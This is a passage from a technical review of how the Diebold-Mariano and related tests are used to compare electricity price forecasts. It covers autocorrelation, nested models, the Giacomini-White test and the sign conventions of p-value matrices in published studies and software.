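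Autocorrelation made little difference in another of the study's comparisons. Adding the article counts to a model without any text reduced the error by 3.6%. The p-value was 0.017 in the ordinary test and 0.025 with seven lags. The seven-lag statistic, about 2.24, also exceeds the fixed-smoothing critical value of 2.14.

A bootstrap with seven-day blocks and Newey-West with about seven lags use nearly the same information, so their agreement on Fields is not independent confirmation. The bootstrap also has problems in short samples. A period of 135 days contains only 19 complete weeks, and blocks that can't extend beyond the ends of the period rarely include its first and last days. The first day is in one of the 129 possible blocks, while a day in the middle is in seven.

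### Long memory

All these corrections assume that the correlation fades quickly enough for the autocovariances to have a finite sum. If they shrink so slowly that the sum is infinite, the series has long memory, and the variance of its mean no longer falls in proportion to $1/T$. For example, if the autocorrelations decline like $k^{-0.6}$, the standard error falls like $T^{-0.3}$ instead of $T^{-0.5}$, and a test period four times as long reduces it by 34% instead of 50%.

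If the loss differential has long memory, the usual estimators produce standard errors that are too small, and the problem gets worse as the test period grows. Long memory is also hard to identify, because a structural break in the differential can produce autocorrelations that decline just as slowly, and a year or two of data is rarely enough to distinguish the two. If the Newey-West standard error keeps rising as the number of lags goes from 7 to 14 to 30, the reported p-value is probably too low.

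Loss differentials can be stationary and still strongly autocorrelated. *Electricity Price Forecasting* applies the augmented Dickey-Fuller test, whose null hypothesis is that shocks to the series never fade, and rejects it for its loss differentials. In a long enough sample, the test also rejects this null for an AR(1) process with a coefficient of 0.8, which would inflate an uncorrected DM statistic by a factor of three. The study also corrects for autocorrelation, so its conclusions don't rest on the stationarity test alone.

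### What electricity studies do

Practice varies, even among studies that share models and data:

| Study | Standard error | Further adjustments or checks |
|---|---|---|
| Lago and colleagues | Ordinary standard deviation | None |
| Grothe and colleagues | Ordinary standard deviation | None |
| *Electricity Price Forecasting* | Newey-West, 7 lags | Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction |
| *Assessing the Performance-Efficiency Trade-off* | Newey-West, $T^{0.25}$ lags | t distribution |
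| Ning and Zhu | Ordinary standard deviation | Newey-West with 7 lags, t distribution, block bootstrap |

Lago and colleagues' influential recommendations include a daily version of the test, which deals with the larger of the two problems, the correlation between hours. Their formula has no term for correlation between days, however, so a study that follows it exactly may still have a false alarm rate of 10% or 15% instead of 5%. This matters for the many published statistics between 2 and 3, but hardly at all for a statistic of 8.

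*Assessing the Performance-Efficiency Trade-off* uses the test only to choose input variables, with data from 2023. Its forecasts for most models start 24 hours apart, which the paper says makes them independent. This spacing prevents the forecast days from overlapping, but their losses can still be correlated because of weather spells and persistent model errors, so the Newey-West correction is still necessary. For ChronosX, the validation forecasts start every hour, and neighbouring ones share 23 of their 24 hours. If the test used all of them, the fourth-root rule would give nine lags, far fewer than the overlap requires. Using too few lags would have made false findings of improvement more likely, but the study found no significant improvement for ChronosX, so the error probably did no harm.

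Ning and Zhu's approach is the most informative of the five, because readers can see which results depend on the standard error. Making the corrected test the main one would be safer still. Their main p-values use the ordinary standard deviation, and someone who read only those would take 0.043 as the p-value for Fields.

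## Estimated models, retraining and changing markets

The DM test uses only two series of losses, but in most electricity studies those losses come from models re-estimated every day. The loss differential therefore depends on the training data and retraining schedule as well as the models. It can also change when the market changes.

### Forecasts, not models

Diebold insists that the test was meant to compare forecasts, not models. The same model can produce different forecasts depending on the data used to train it. Lago and colleagues, for example, trained LEAR on windows of 56, 84, 1,092 and 1,456 days. Each window gives a different set of forecasts, so a DM test result for one need not hold for the others.

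In Diebold's view, researchers who want to know which model is closer to the truth should use all the data, because setting aside part of the sample for testing wastes information. He recommends an F-test for comparing two linear models when one contains the other. For comparing many models, he recommends an information criterion such as the AIC (Akaike information criterion), which rewards fit and penalizes the number of parameters. He accepts, however, that out-of-sample comparisons can show in which historical episodes a model did well.

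In their 2015 reply, *Comment*, Hansen and Timmermann defend out-of-sample tests as a protection against data mining. Adding useless variables to a regression always improves its fit to the estimation data but usually worsens its forecasts of new data. They simulated a researcher who tries every combination of four variables from a pool of useless ones and keeps the best. They set a margin of victory that a single useless model reaches 5% of the time in-sample. Out-of-sample, the researcher needed a pool of 20 variables, which gives 4,845 models, to have the same 5% chance of reaching that margin. The protection is incomplete, because a researcher who also tries different start dates for the test period can more than quadruple a 5% rate of false alarms.

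For electricity prices, Hansen and Timmermann have the better case. The usual aim is to forecast well rather than to describe the market correctly, and it is unclear how to count a neural network's parameters for an information criterion. Diebold's point should still affect how researchers word their conclusions, because the winner of a DM test is a whole procedure, including the inputs, the training window and the retraining schedule.

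*Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) cites Diebold's warning and adds three other tests, including Clark-West and Giacomini-White, as a robustness check. All three also use out-of-sample losses, so the objection that models are better compared on the full sample still applies.

### When one model contains the other

Researchers often test whether an additional input, such as the gas price, improves a model. The models with and without this input are nested, because the larger one becomes the smaller one when the new coefficient is zero. If the gas price adds no predictive information and both models use their true coefficients, their forecasts are identical, so the loss differential is zero every day and the DM statistic is 0/0.

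In practice the coefficients are estimates, so the forecasts differ slightly. Suppose a series $y_t$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ and is otherwise unpredictable. The small model always forecasts zero, which is correct. The large model forecasts $\bar y$, the average of the last $R$ days. With squared errors, the large model's loss minus the small model's is

$$d_t = (y_t - \bar y)^2 - y_t^2 = \bar y^2 - 2\,y_t\,\bar y$$

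This has an expected value of $\sigma^2/R$ and a standard deviation of about $2\sigma^2/\sqrt{R}$. Both shrink towards zero as the training window grows. If the test period grows along with it, the statistic does not converge to a normal distribution, because $\bar y$ changes slowly and affects both the numerator and the denominator.

The expected value is positive, so the large model is at a disadvantage. With $k$ useless coefficients and $T$ test days, the DM statistic is centred not on zero but roughly on

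$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{kT/R}$$

For ten useless inputs, a year of testing and a four-year window, this is 0.8, so a one-sided test at the 5% level would wrongly favour the large model less than 1% of the time.

Kenneth West showed in 1996 how to add the uncertainty of the estimated coefficients to the standard error when the models are not nested. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht explain in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (2024) that this extra term vanishes if the researcher fits and judges the models with the same loss, or if the test period is short compared with the training sample. A network trained on the log score and judged by the CRPS doesn't meet the first condition. For nested models, Todd Clark and Michael McCracken derived the test statistic's non-normal distribution, whose critical values depend on the number of extra coefficients and on the ratio of $T$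 to $R$.

Clark and West instead correct the differential by subtracting the squared difference between the two forecasts from the large model's squared error. In the example this removes $\bar y^2$ and leaves $-2y_t\bar y$, which has mean zero. The corrected test checks whether the extra inputs contain any useful information, but a large model can pass it and still forecast worse than the small one. Hansen and Timmermann also note that compensating large models for their complexity weakens the protection against data mining. The correction is for squared errors, so it can't simply be applied to the CRPS.

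Corradi and colleagues cover a wider case, in which each model has its own inputs but only the shared ones matter. They add a little random noise to the numerator and denominator of the DM statistic to keep it from becoming 0/0. In their simulations, the ordinary DM test was very conservative for such overlapping models and rejected too often for models that really differed.

Gianfreda and colleagues used the ordinary test on nested electricity price models and called this "a deliberate choice". Their benchmarks contained only past prices and calendar variables, while the larger models added demand, wind, solar and fuel prices. They argued that the test is conservative for nested models and may miss real improvements. The formula above supports this argument. Their test periods were half as long as their training windows, so six useless inputs in a single-hour model would shift the statistic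 by about 0.9. The least-squares models for all 24 hours jointly had up to 75 extra inputs per equation, enough for a shift of about 3. This makes their finding that the larger Bayesian models significantly beat the benchmark for most hours more convincing. An insignificant result would have been weak evidence about whether the inputs mattered.

### The Giacomini-White test

Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, distinguish two approaches to inference. West's approach concerns how accurate the models would be with their true coefficients. Giacomini and White's approach, from *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2006), treats estimation error as part of the forecasting method. This second approach is closer to what a trader needs to know, because traders have only estimated coefficients to forecast with.

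The test works as follows:

1. Retrain both models on a window of fixed length that moves forward with the forecasts. Estimation error then never dies out, so the differential between nested models doesn't collapse to zero.
2. Calculate the daily loss differential $d_t$.
3. Choose some variables $h_{t-1}$ that are known before the auction for day $t$. The usual choice is a constant and the previous day's differential.
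4. Multiply them by the differential, $z_t = h_{t-1}d_t$, and average the products over the test period.
5. Calculate the statistic

$$W = T\,\bar z'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\,\bar z, \qquad \hat\Omega = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_t z_t'$$

*On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (2021) gives the large-sample distribution of $W$ under the null hypothesis as chi-squared, with one degree of freedom for each variable in $h$. With two variables, the 5% critical value is 5.99. In the earlier ten-day example, the nine days that have a predecessor give a statistic of 5.80 (p = 0.055). In large samples, this test is equivalent to testing whether both coefficients in the earlier regression are zero.

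A rejection can therefore mean either that one forecaster is better on average or that past differentials help predict future ones (*Realized Stochastic Volatility Models with Skew-t Distributions for Volatility and Tail Risk*, 2024). Suppose forecasters A and B are equally good over a year, but the differential has an autocorrelation of 0.3, perhaps because A does better in windy weeks and B in calm ones. The autocorrelation alone raises $W$ to about 28, a very strong rejection. An autocorrelation of 0.13 is enough to reach the critical value.

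$W$ is never negative, so only the sign of the mean differential shows which forecaster is better. Even then, "A is significantly better" may be wrong, because the rejection could come entirely from autocorrelation while the mean is close to zero. Reporting the ordinary DM statistic alongside $W$ is safer. The volatility study reports how often the regression predicts a larger loss for one model than for the other, which is also useful to someone who wants to switch between them.

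Lago and colleagues prefer the Giacomini-White test to the DM test because it is more general and because, they say, it accounts for parameter estimation uncertainty "through 'conditioning'". The first reason is sound, but the second is misleading because the fixed training window deals with estimation error. With a constant as the only variable in $h$, the test is practically the DM test with an ordinary standard deviation. *Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables* (2021), another electricity study, gives a different reason for preferring it, which is that it allows the data to be heterogeneous instead of stationary. Even when the p-value is valid, the average loss difference may describe a changing market poorly.

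The null hypothesis itself is also hard to believe. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, factorize the difference between two squared errors. Given everything known before the auction, the expected differential between forecasts $f_A$ and $f_B$ is

$$E(d_t \mid \text{past}) = (f_A - f_B)\,\big(f_A + f_B - 2E(y_t \mid \text{past})\big)$$

If two forecasts are 80 and 90 EUR/MWh, the expected difference between their squared errors is zero only if the expected price is exactly 85. The expected price would have to be midway between the forecasts every day, even though the forecasts contain estimation errors that don't affect the market. Equal expected accuracy given all past information is therefore practically impossible. The test with only a constant and one lag checks a weaker condition, which can hold.

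Zhu and Timmermann also show what happens when researchers use the Giacomini-White statistic with only a constant to test for equal average accuracy. That version doesn't correct for autocorrelation, because there would be none under the strict null hypothesis. They simulated 10,000 test periods in which a 30-day average and a constant forecast were equally accurate on average, with errors that were more or less skewed. With 1,000 forecasts and a nominal level of 5%, the false alarm rates were:

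| Skewness of the errors (absolute value) | Giacomini-White | DM with Newey-West | t-test on two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| 6.2 | 10.4% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 33.5 | 35.2% | 28.9% | 6.6% |

The last column shows the results of an ordinary t-test on the average differentials from the two halves of the test period. Its false alarm rate is close to 5%, but with only two blocks the statistic must exceed 12.7 for the test to reject, so it would miss most real differences. With twelve monthly blocks, the critical value falls to 2.20. The bottom row is an extreme case, but it shows that a standard error robust to autocorrelation doesn't protect against very skewed errors.

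Other simulations are more favourable. McCracken (2019), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, finds that Giacomini and White's tests can be accurate and powerful in large enough samples. However, McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, gives a counterexample in which a statistic that should be normal grows without limit although the null hypothesis is true. It is easy to see how this could happen with a model trained only once. Its estimation error is then a single random draw that helps or harms every later forecast, much like the coin toss described earlier, and a longer test period never averages it out. Daily retraining on a moving window avoids this particular problem. (Neural networks add a random component of their own through their starting weights.)

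### Do common shocks cancel?

The European energy crisis of 2021 and 2022 is a hard test of Diebold's argument that shared shocks cancel out of the loss differential. In the German data used in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Ben Amor and Ziel, 2025), the average price was 56 EUR/MWh from October 2018 to mid-January 2022 and 135 EUR/MWh over the next three years, while the standard deviation rose from 53 to 116.

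They report mean absolute errors for each test year, and the average differentials can be calculated from these. LEAR and the deep neural network (DNN) are Lago and colleagues' models with fuel prices added. The naive forecast repeats the price from a week earlier. Ben Amor and Ziel call the linear recurrent model a Kalman filter.

| Difference in mean absolute error, EUR/MWh | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
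|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive minus DNN | 55.9 | 19.4 | 17.3 | 30.9 |
| LEAR minus DNN | 4.90 | 3.87 | 1.28 | 3.35 |
| LEAR without fuel prices minus LEAR with them | 2.69 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.18 |
| Linear recurrent model minus DNN | -0.04 | 0.31 | -2.30 | -0.68 |
| *DNN's own error, for comparison* | 29.7 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 19.7 |

Some of the shock cancels between the DNN and LEAR. The DNN's error fell by more than half from 2022 to 2023, while its lead over LEAR shrank by only a fifth. But the crisis raised the naive forecast's error far more than the DNN's, so most of the shock stayed in the loss differential between those two. A shock cancels only if it adds the same amount to both losses. If it multiplies both by the same factor, the difference between them grows by that factor too.

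The clearest failure is in the third row. Fuel prices improved LEAR's forecasts by 2.69 EUR/MWh in 2022, when expensive gas drove the electricity price, but by less than a tenth of that in 2024. About three quarters of the three-year gain comes from 2022. Ben Amor and Ziel's finding that fuel prices improve LEAR substantially holds for the period as a whole, but the average gain of 1.18 EUR/MWh is almost twice the gain in 2023 and about five times the gain in 2024, so it is a poor guide to how much fuel prices help outside a crisis.

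The direction also changes in the fourth row. The linear recurrent model significantly beat the DNN in the Giacomini-White test (p = 0.047), but without 2024 the DNN would have been slightly ahead. The linear model's lead depends on 2024 whether the test covered two years, according to the caption of the test results, or three, like the accuracy tables.

Diebold allows for breaks that recur in a stable pattern, because a long enough series with such breaks can still be stationary. Winter spells of little wind may be breaks of this kind, but a crisis that occurs once in a three-year test period isn't, or at least the data can't show that it is.

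### When a few days decide the result

The errors in 2024 were smaller than in 2022 but more concentrated in a few hours. The root mean squared error is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error when errors are normally distributed, and a larger ratio indicates heavier tails. The DNN's ratio was 1.40 in 2022, 1.46 in 2023 and 1.95 in 2024. Prices over the three years ranged from -500 to 936 EUR/MWh.

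An extreme day affects both the numerator and the denominator of the DM statistic. Suppose the differential is $M$ on $k$ days of the test period and practically zero on all others. If the days are treated as uncorrelated, then

$$|DM| = \frac{\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 - k/T}} \approx \sqrt{k}$$

The size of $M$ cancels, so a single win gives a statistic of about 1 however large it is. Four equal wins give about 2, which is just significant. A forecaster who did better by the same amount on four spike days and tied on the other 361 would therefore pass the test. If the four days were consecutive, Newey-West with seven lags would cut the statistic to about 1.1, which is reasonable because they may be a single weather event.

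Volatile periods can also make a steady advantage harder to detect. Suppose A is better by 0.5 EUR/MWh on average in each of three years, and the daily differential has a standard deviation of 5 in two calm years and 15 in a crisis year. On the calm years alone, the DM statistic has an absolute value of 2.7. Adding the crisis year lowers it to 1.7, despite the 365 extra days, because that year contributes 82% of the variance.

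One remedy is to divide both losses by a measure of volatility from the preceding weeks. Since the divisor is known before the auction, a proper loss stays proper. But the scaling changes the hypothesis being tested, because an error of 10 EUR/MWh then counts for less in volatile periods, when a trader may care about it most.

### Following the differential through time

A plot of the cumulative loss differential shows most of these problems. A steady advantage produces a roughly straight line, a break bends it, and a spike makes it jump. For the linear recurrent model and the DNN, the yearly averages imply that the line was near -15 at the end of 2022, near +100 a year later and near -740 at the end of 2024, so the linear recurrent model was not steadily better. Diebold also suggests plotting the differential itself and its autocorrelations, and testing for trends and breaks.

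The next step is to repeat the test for separate periods. Researchers should fix the periods in advance or define them by something unrelated to the results, such as calendar years or the level of gas prices. Choosing the dates from the plot would be another form of data mining. The test also has less power over shorter periods. Treating the three yearly averages in the table as three blocks gives a t-statistic of only 2.5 even for the naive forecast's deficit of 31 EUR/MWh, below the critical value of 4.3. Monthly averages would be more useful for a formal test, though yearly averages would better describe what changed.

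Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi's fluctuation test, from 2010, avoids having to choose break dates. It moves a window of $m$ days through the test period and calculates a DM-type statistic at each position:

$$F_t = \frac{1}{\hat\omega\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j=t-m/2}^{t+m/2-1} d_j$$

Here $\hat\omega^2$ is the long-run variance estimated from the whole period. The null hypothesis is that the forecasters are equally good at every point in time, and the test rejects it if the largest $|F_t|$ exceeds a critical value. Because the test uses the largest of many statistics, this critical value is higher than the 1.96 used for a single statistic. At the 5% level, it is about 3.0 when the window covers 30% of the test period and 2.8 when it covers half.

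The fluctuation test can detect an advantage that reverses and therefore averages out to zero. It is less suitable when the variance changes a lot, because it uses the same $\hat\omega$ for every window. With standard deviations of 15 and 5 as above, it would overstate the evidence in the crisis year by more than half and understate it in the calm years by almost half. A plot of the window averages with separately estimated standard errors is a useful addition, although the test's critical values don't apply to it.

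### Should a test choose the forecaster?

Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, objects to using the DM test to choose between forecasting models. A hypothesis test rejects the null hypothesis only when the evidence against it is strong, but a forecaster usually has no reason to protect either model in this way. The test also gives no ranking in the "demilitarized zone" of insignificant results, yet someone who needs a forecast tomorrow must still pick a model. And the null hypothesis is implausible because two different models almost certainly don't have exactly equal expected losses.

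Kunst also argues that the test penalizes complexity twice. Estimation errors already increase the out-of-sample losses of large models. If the larger model must also win by a significant margin, the researcher will reject models that do forecast better. Kunst (2018) notes that adding such tests to a forecast comparison tends to increase support for the simpler model.

Kunst's simulations gave more mixed results than the argument suggests. The simulated series had both an autoregressive and a moving-average component, and the candidate models had one or both. The test rarely found a significant difference between the models, which is unsurprising with only ten forecasts per series. But keeping the simple autoregressive model unless a rival was significantly better generally gave more accurate forecasts than picking the model with the lowest recent error. The simple model's forecasts were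 robust, and the rule prevented switches based on noise. Choosing by AIC gave even better forecasts when the autoregressive component was strong. When the moving-average model was the default, requiring significance improved accuracy for some series and reduced it for others.

Kunst is right that if two forecasters need the same resources to run, the one with the lower average loss is the better choice, even with a p-value of 0.4. But the resources needed often differ. Ben Amor and Ziel's best model had a mean absolute error of 17.625 EUR/MWh, compared with 17.632 for the average of two simpler models' forecasts, and the test found no significant difference (p = 0.598). The best model took about 10 hours to train and run, while the two simpler models took 21 hours in total. When accuracy is this close, it is sensible to choose by computing time. A company that already has a working system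 would also want good evidence before paying to replace it, and for that decision a confidence interval for the gain is more useful than a p-value.

Unlike a forecaster choosing a method privately, readers of a published claim that a new method is more accurate need to know whether the result would probably hold in another test period. The DM test addresses this question with respect to sampling noise, provided that the next period resembles the last.

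## Conventions for signs and p-values in a model matrix

A model matrix is a square table of DM test results with the same forecasters in its rows and columns. Suppose A, B and C have mean daily losses of 4.00, 4.10 and 4.20 EUR/MWh, and the standard error of the difference is 0.07 for every pair. If each cell contains the DM statistic for the row forecaster's loss minus the column forecaster's loss, the matrix is:

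| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | -1.43 | -2.86 |
| **B** | 1.43 | | -1.43 |
| **C** | 2.86 | 1.43 | |

Many studies print one-sided p-values instead. If the null hypothesis is that the row forecaster is at least as good as the column forecaster, the same results become:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | 0.923 | 0.998 |
| **B** | 0.077 | | 0.923 |
| **C** | 0.002 | 0.077 | |

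Low values have opposite meanings in the two matrices, so reading one by the rules of the other reverses the ranking. The lowest statistic, -2.86, is in A's row and means that the row forecaster is better, while the lowest p-value, 0.002, is in C's row and means that the column forecaster is better.

### Reading an unfamiliar matrix

The following steps work for any model matrix:

1. Find out what the entries are. Negative numbers mean that they are statistics. If every entry is between 0 and 1, they are almost certainly p-values. Whole numbers from 0 to 24 are probably counts of hours.
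2. Check that a lower loss is better. If the authors define scores as rewards, every sign flips.
3. For statistics, find the order of subtraction. If lower is better and the cell is row minus column, a negative entry means that the row forecaster did better. If it is column minus row, a negative entry means that the column forecaster did.
4. For p-values, find out whether the test is one-sided. If the study doesn't say, compare the two cells for the same pair. They are equal in a two-sided test and add up to one in a one-sided test. A two-sided p-value doesn't show who won, so the reader also needs the mean losses or the signs of the statistics.
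5. For one-sided p-values, find out which axis holds the forecaster that a small p-value shows to be better. The caption usually gives this.
6. Check the answer against a pair whose mean scores are known. A good model and a naive benchmark are a suitable pair, because the gap is too large for rounding to reverse it.

The last step is worth doing even if the caption seems clear, because captions, formulas and axis labels sometimes contradict each other. The mean scores must come from the same days and the same loss as the test.

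### What the software returns

According to epftoolbox's *Diebold-Mariano test* page, the library's DM function takes the actual prices and two sets of point forecasts, and returns a one-sided p-value. A small p-value is evidence that the second set of forecasts is more accurate than the first.

An example in the documentation uses 728 days of Nord Pool prices, with an ensemble of LEAR models as the first forecast and an ensemble of DNNs as the second. The daily version of the test gives a p-value of 0.003, so the DNN ensemble is significantly better. Lago and colleagues also report a lower mean absolute error for the DNN ensemble in this market (1.667, compared with 1.738 for the LEAR ensemble), which confirms the direction.

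The hour-by-hour version returns 24 p-values for the same forecasts, and 14 of them are below 0.05. But the p-values for the first two hours of the day are above 0.99, which means the LEAR ensemble is significantly better in those hours. A reader who looks only for small p-values would miss this.

Two widely available R functions run a two-sided test by default and offer one-sided tests in both directions, but they define "less" in opposite ways. In *dm.test*, the manual page for the forecast package, Athanasopoulos and Kuroptev define "less" as the alternative that the second method is less accurate. In the multDM package, the *DM.test* manual page defines it as the alternative that the first forecast is less accurate. The package's source code, *R/DM.test.R*, matches this definition, since it subtracts the second loss from the first and uses the upper tail of the distribution for "less".

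The table shows what each function would return for the ten-day example, in which A had the lower average loss and the DM statistic was -2.45. A is the first forecast throughout.

| Function | Setting | A small p-value means | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| epftoolbox, DM | (only one) | Second forecast is better | 0.993 |
| forecast, dm.test | "two.sided" (default) | Accuracy differs | 0.045 |
| | "greater" | Second forecast is better | 0.977 |
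| | "less" | First forecast is better | 0.023 |
| multDM, DM.test | "same" (default) | Accuracy differs | 0.014 |
| | "less" | Second forecast is better | 0.993 |
| | "more" | First forecast is better | 0.007 |

The forecast package's p-values are less extreme because it applies the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction, which matters with only ten days of data. A larger risk is that the option "less" gives a p-value of 0.023 in one package and 0.993 in the other. The option name "same" is also misleading, since it selects the alternative hypothesis that the forecasts differ in accuracy.

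None of these functions calculates the CRPS, so the researcher has to supply it. The dm.test function takes forecast errors and raises their absolute values to a power, which is 2 by default. If the inputs are daily CRPS values, the power has to be 1; otherwise the function compares squared CRPS values. Squaring can reverse the result, as in the earlier example of two days' losses.

The other two functions require prices and forecasts as inputs. A simple workaround is to set every price to zero, enter the CRPS values in place of the forecasts, and choose absolute errors, which then equal the CRPS values.

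### Published heat maps

Most electricity studies print p-values as a heat map, while a few, such as Lebedev and colleagues, print signed statistics. Three heat maps for probabilistic forecasts come from Narajewski (2022), in *Probabilistic forecasting of German electricity imbalance prices*, Hanus and Baruník (2025), in *Learning the Probability Distributions of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices*, and Brusaferri, Ballarino and colleagues (2024), in *On-line conformalized neural networks ensembles for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*. Here they are beside three from studies discussed earlier:

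| Study | Loss | Entries | Better forecaster if p is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lago and colleagues | Absolute error | Giacomini-White p-values | Horizontal axis |
| *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures* | Absolute error | One-sided DM p-values | Horizontal axis |
| Nitka and Weron | CRPS | One-sided DM p-values | Horizontal axis |
| Narajewski | CRPS | One-sided DM p-values | Horizontal axis |
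| Hanus and Baruník | CRPS | One-sided DM p-values | Horizontal axis |
| Brusaferri and colleagues | Pinball loss, interval score, absolute error | DM p-values | Captions don't say |

Each cell usually tests whether the forecaster on the horizontal axis is better than the one on the vertical axis, and epftoolbox's plotting function follows this convention. Green typically marks small p-values and black those of 0.10 or more, so a good forecaster has a green column and a poor one has a green row. In Lago and colleagues' map for Germany, the whole row for LEAR with a 56-day training window is green because every other model significantly beats it. The DNN ensemble has a green column in all five markets.

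Two forecasters are statistically indistinguishable only if both of the cells comparing them are black. In their caption, Hanus and Baruník interpret a black cell as no significant difference, but it shows only that a one-sided p-value is above 0.10, and that value could be 0.3 or 0.999. For example, their best model overall, LEAR-QRM, which applies quantile regression to the average of several LEAR forecasts, had a CRPS less than half that of either naive benchmark in every period. The cells in its row and the benchmarks' columns must still be black, because they test whether the benchmarks are better.

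The same study shows why the scores and the test must cover the same days. Its matrix covers 1,649 days, but its CRPS table splits them into four periods. An average of two neural networks beat LEAR with quantile regression averaging (LEAR-QRA) in three periods totalling 1,284 days, but LEAR-QRA did much better in the remaining period, 2022. Weighting the periods by length gives a mean CRPS of 5.50 for LEAR-QRA and 5.55 for the network average, so the full-period statistic must favour LEAR-QRA. A reader who checked the matrix's direction using only the three periods won by the network average would wrongly conclude that the axes were swapped.

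Narajewski's results are easier to check. The forecasts are for imbalance prices, which grid operators charge or pay when market participants deviate from their schedules. A combination of two models had a mean CRPS of 22.94, compared with 23.04 for the naive forecast. The p-value in the combination's column and the naive forecast's row should therefore be below 0.5, even though the difference isn't significant.

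Axis labels can also mislead. Nitka and Weron's published code enters the row's daily CRPS first and the column's second, and tests whether the second is better. The columns run along the horizontal axis, so the map follows the usual convention. But the code names the column forecaster "model2" and labels the horizontal axis "Model 1". A disabled title, "is model 2 better than model 1", would point readers to the wrong axis if it were displayed. The map also prints each p-value as a number and sorts the forecasters by CRPS, so readers can easily check the direction.

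Brusaferri and colleagues misinterpret a rejection in their text. They subtract model $M_j$'s loss from model $M_i$'s, and their null hypothesis is that the expected difference is zero or negative. They write that a rejection suggests $M_i$ is better, but it favours $M_j$, because the null hypothesis is that $M_i$ is at least as good as $M_j$.

Readers can work out the direction of the heat maps from the models' mean scores. For German prices, quantile regression averaging had an average pinball loss of 1.557, and a network with a Johnson's SU distribution and online conformal correction had a lower loss of 1.450. If the significant cell for this pair is in the network's column, the better forecasters are on the horizontal axis.

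*A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures* adds a second kind of matrix, which counts the hours in which the forecaster on the horizontal axis is significantly better at the 5% level, so a larger number favors the column. The study compares boosting with multiple testing (BMT), which adds one input at a time and typically keeps fewer than ten, with LASSO and the Elastic Net, a LASSO variant with an additional penalty. In Germany and Luxembourg, the Elastic Net is significantly better than BMT in six hours, BMT is significantly better in two, and there is no significant difference in the remaining 16. The two counts for a pair add up to at most 24.

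### What a correct matrix must satisfy

If all pairs share the same days and the same loss, the entries have to fit together. As in the ten-day example, swapping two forecasters reverses the sign of the mean differential. The standard error stays the same, even with a correction for autocorrelation, because the variance and the autocovariances are averages of products in which two minus signs cancel. Therefore

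$$DM_{BA} = -DM_{AB}$$

A matrix with this property is antisymmetric. For one-sided p-values, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, it follows that

$$p_{BA} = 1 - \Phi(DM_{BA}) = \Phi(DM_{AB}) = 1 - p_{AB}$$

The same is true with a t distribution, because it is also symmetric around zero. Half of the matrix is therefore redundant, since ten forecasters fill 90 cells but form only 45 pairs. The two cells for a pair can't both contain a p-value below 0.5, so two green cells facing each other across the diagonal would indicate an error.

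This rule does not apply to the Giacomini-White test with a constant and the previous day's differential. Its statistic $W$ is the same whichever model comes first, so both cells would have the same p-value unless the researcher uses the sign of the mean differential to decide which cell counts as significant.

The signs of the DM statistics also have to agree across pairs. The mean differential is the difference between two mean losses,

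$$\bar d_{ij} = \bar L_i - \bar L_j$$

so its sign depends only on which forecaster has the lower mean loss. If the rows and columns run from the lowest mean loss to the highest, every entry above the diagonal of a row-minus-column matrix is negative and every entry below it is positive. The three-forecaster matrix has this pattern. With one-sided p-values, the dividing line is 0.5 instead of zero.

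Counting the negative entries in each row recovers the ranking from an unsorted matrix. The count is the number of forecasters with a higher mean loss, so the best of ten forecasters has nine negative entries and the worst has none. A cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, is impossible.

If a published matrix breaks these rules, the simplest explanation is a mistake in the labels or the code. Another is that the pairs cover different days. Suppose A has no forecasts for spring, B has none for summer and C has none for autumn. If the researcher compares each pair on the days they share, A is tested against B in autumn, B against C in spring, and C against A in summer. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the matrix contains a cycle even though every test is correct. Restricting all the tests to days for which every forecaster has a forecast solves this problem.

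The matrix can also conflict with the table of mean scores if the two combine losses differently, for example when the matrix uses the $p=2$ daily loss and the table reports the root mean squared error. Averaging the test statistics from several training runs can have a similar effect, because each statistic is a ratio, and the average of these ratios can differ in sign from the average loss differential.

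These rules don't have to hold for counts of significant hours, since each hour has its own ranking. In Spain, BMT had a slightly lower mean absolute error than the Elastic Net (15.521 against 15.543 EUR/MWh), but each was significantly better than the other in three hours.

### What a correct matrix need not satisfy

The sizes of the statistics need not follow the ranking, because each pair of forecasters has its own standard error. *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures* illustrates this with results for Finland and the Stockholm area. The better forecaster comes first in each pair, and the gaps are differences in mean absolute error. The significance levels are for one-sided tests of single pairs and are not corrected for multiple testing.

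| Pair | Gap in Finland, EUR/MWh | Significant at | Gap in Stockholm, EUR/MWh | Significant at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMT and LASSO | 0.359 | 10% | 0.046 | Not significant |
| BMT and Elastic Net | 0.509 | 5% | 0.308 | 10% |
| LASSO and Elastic Net | 0.150 | 5% | 0.262 | 5% |

In Finland, the smallest gap, 0.150 between LASSO and the Elastic Net, is significant at 5%, while the gap between BMT and LASSO is more than twice as large but significant only at 10%. A one-sided p-value below 0.05 requires a statistic of at least 1.645, so the standard error of the smaller gap can be at most 0.150/1.645 = 0.09. The p-value for the larger gap is between 0.05 and 0.10, which puts its standard error between 0.22 and 0.28. The standard error is probably smaller for LASSO and the Elastic Net because they are similar methods with the same candidate inputs. Their losses tend to rise and fall together,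 so most of the variation cancels in the difference.

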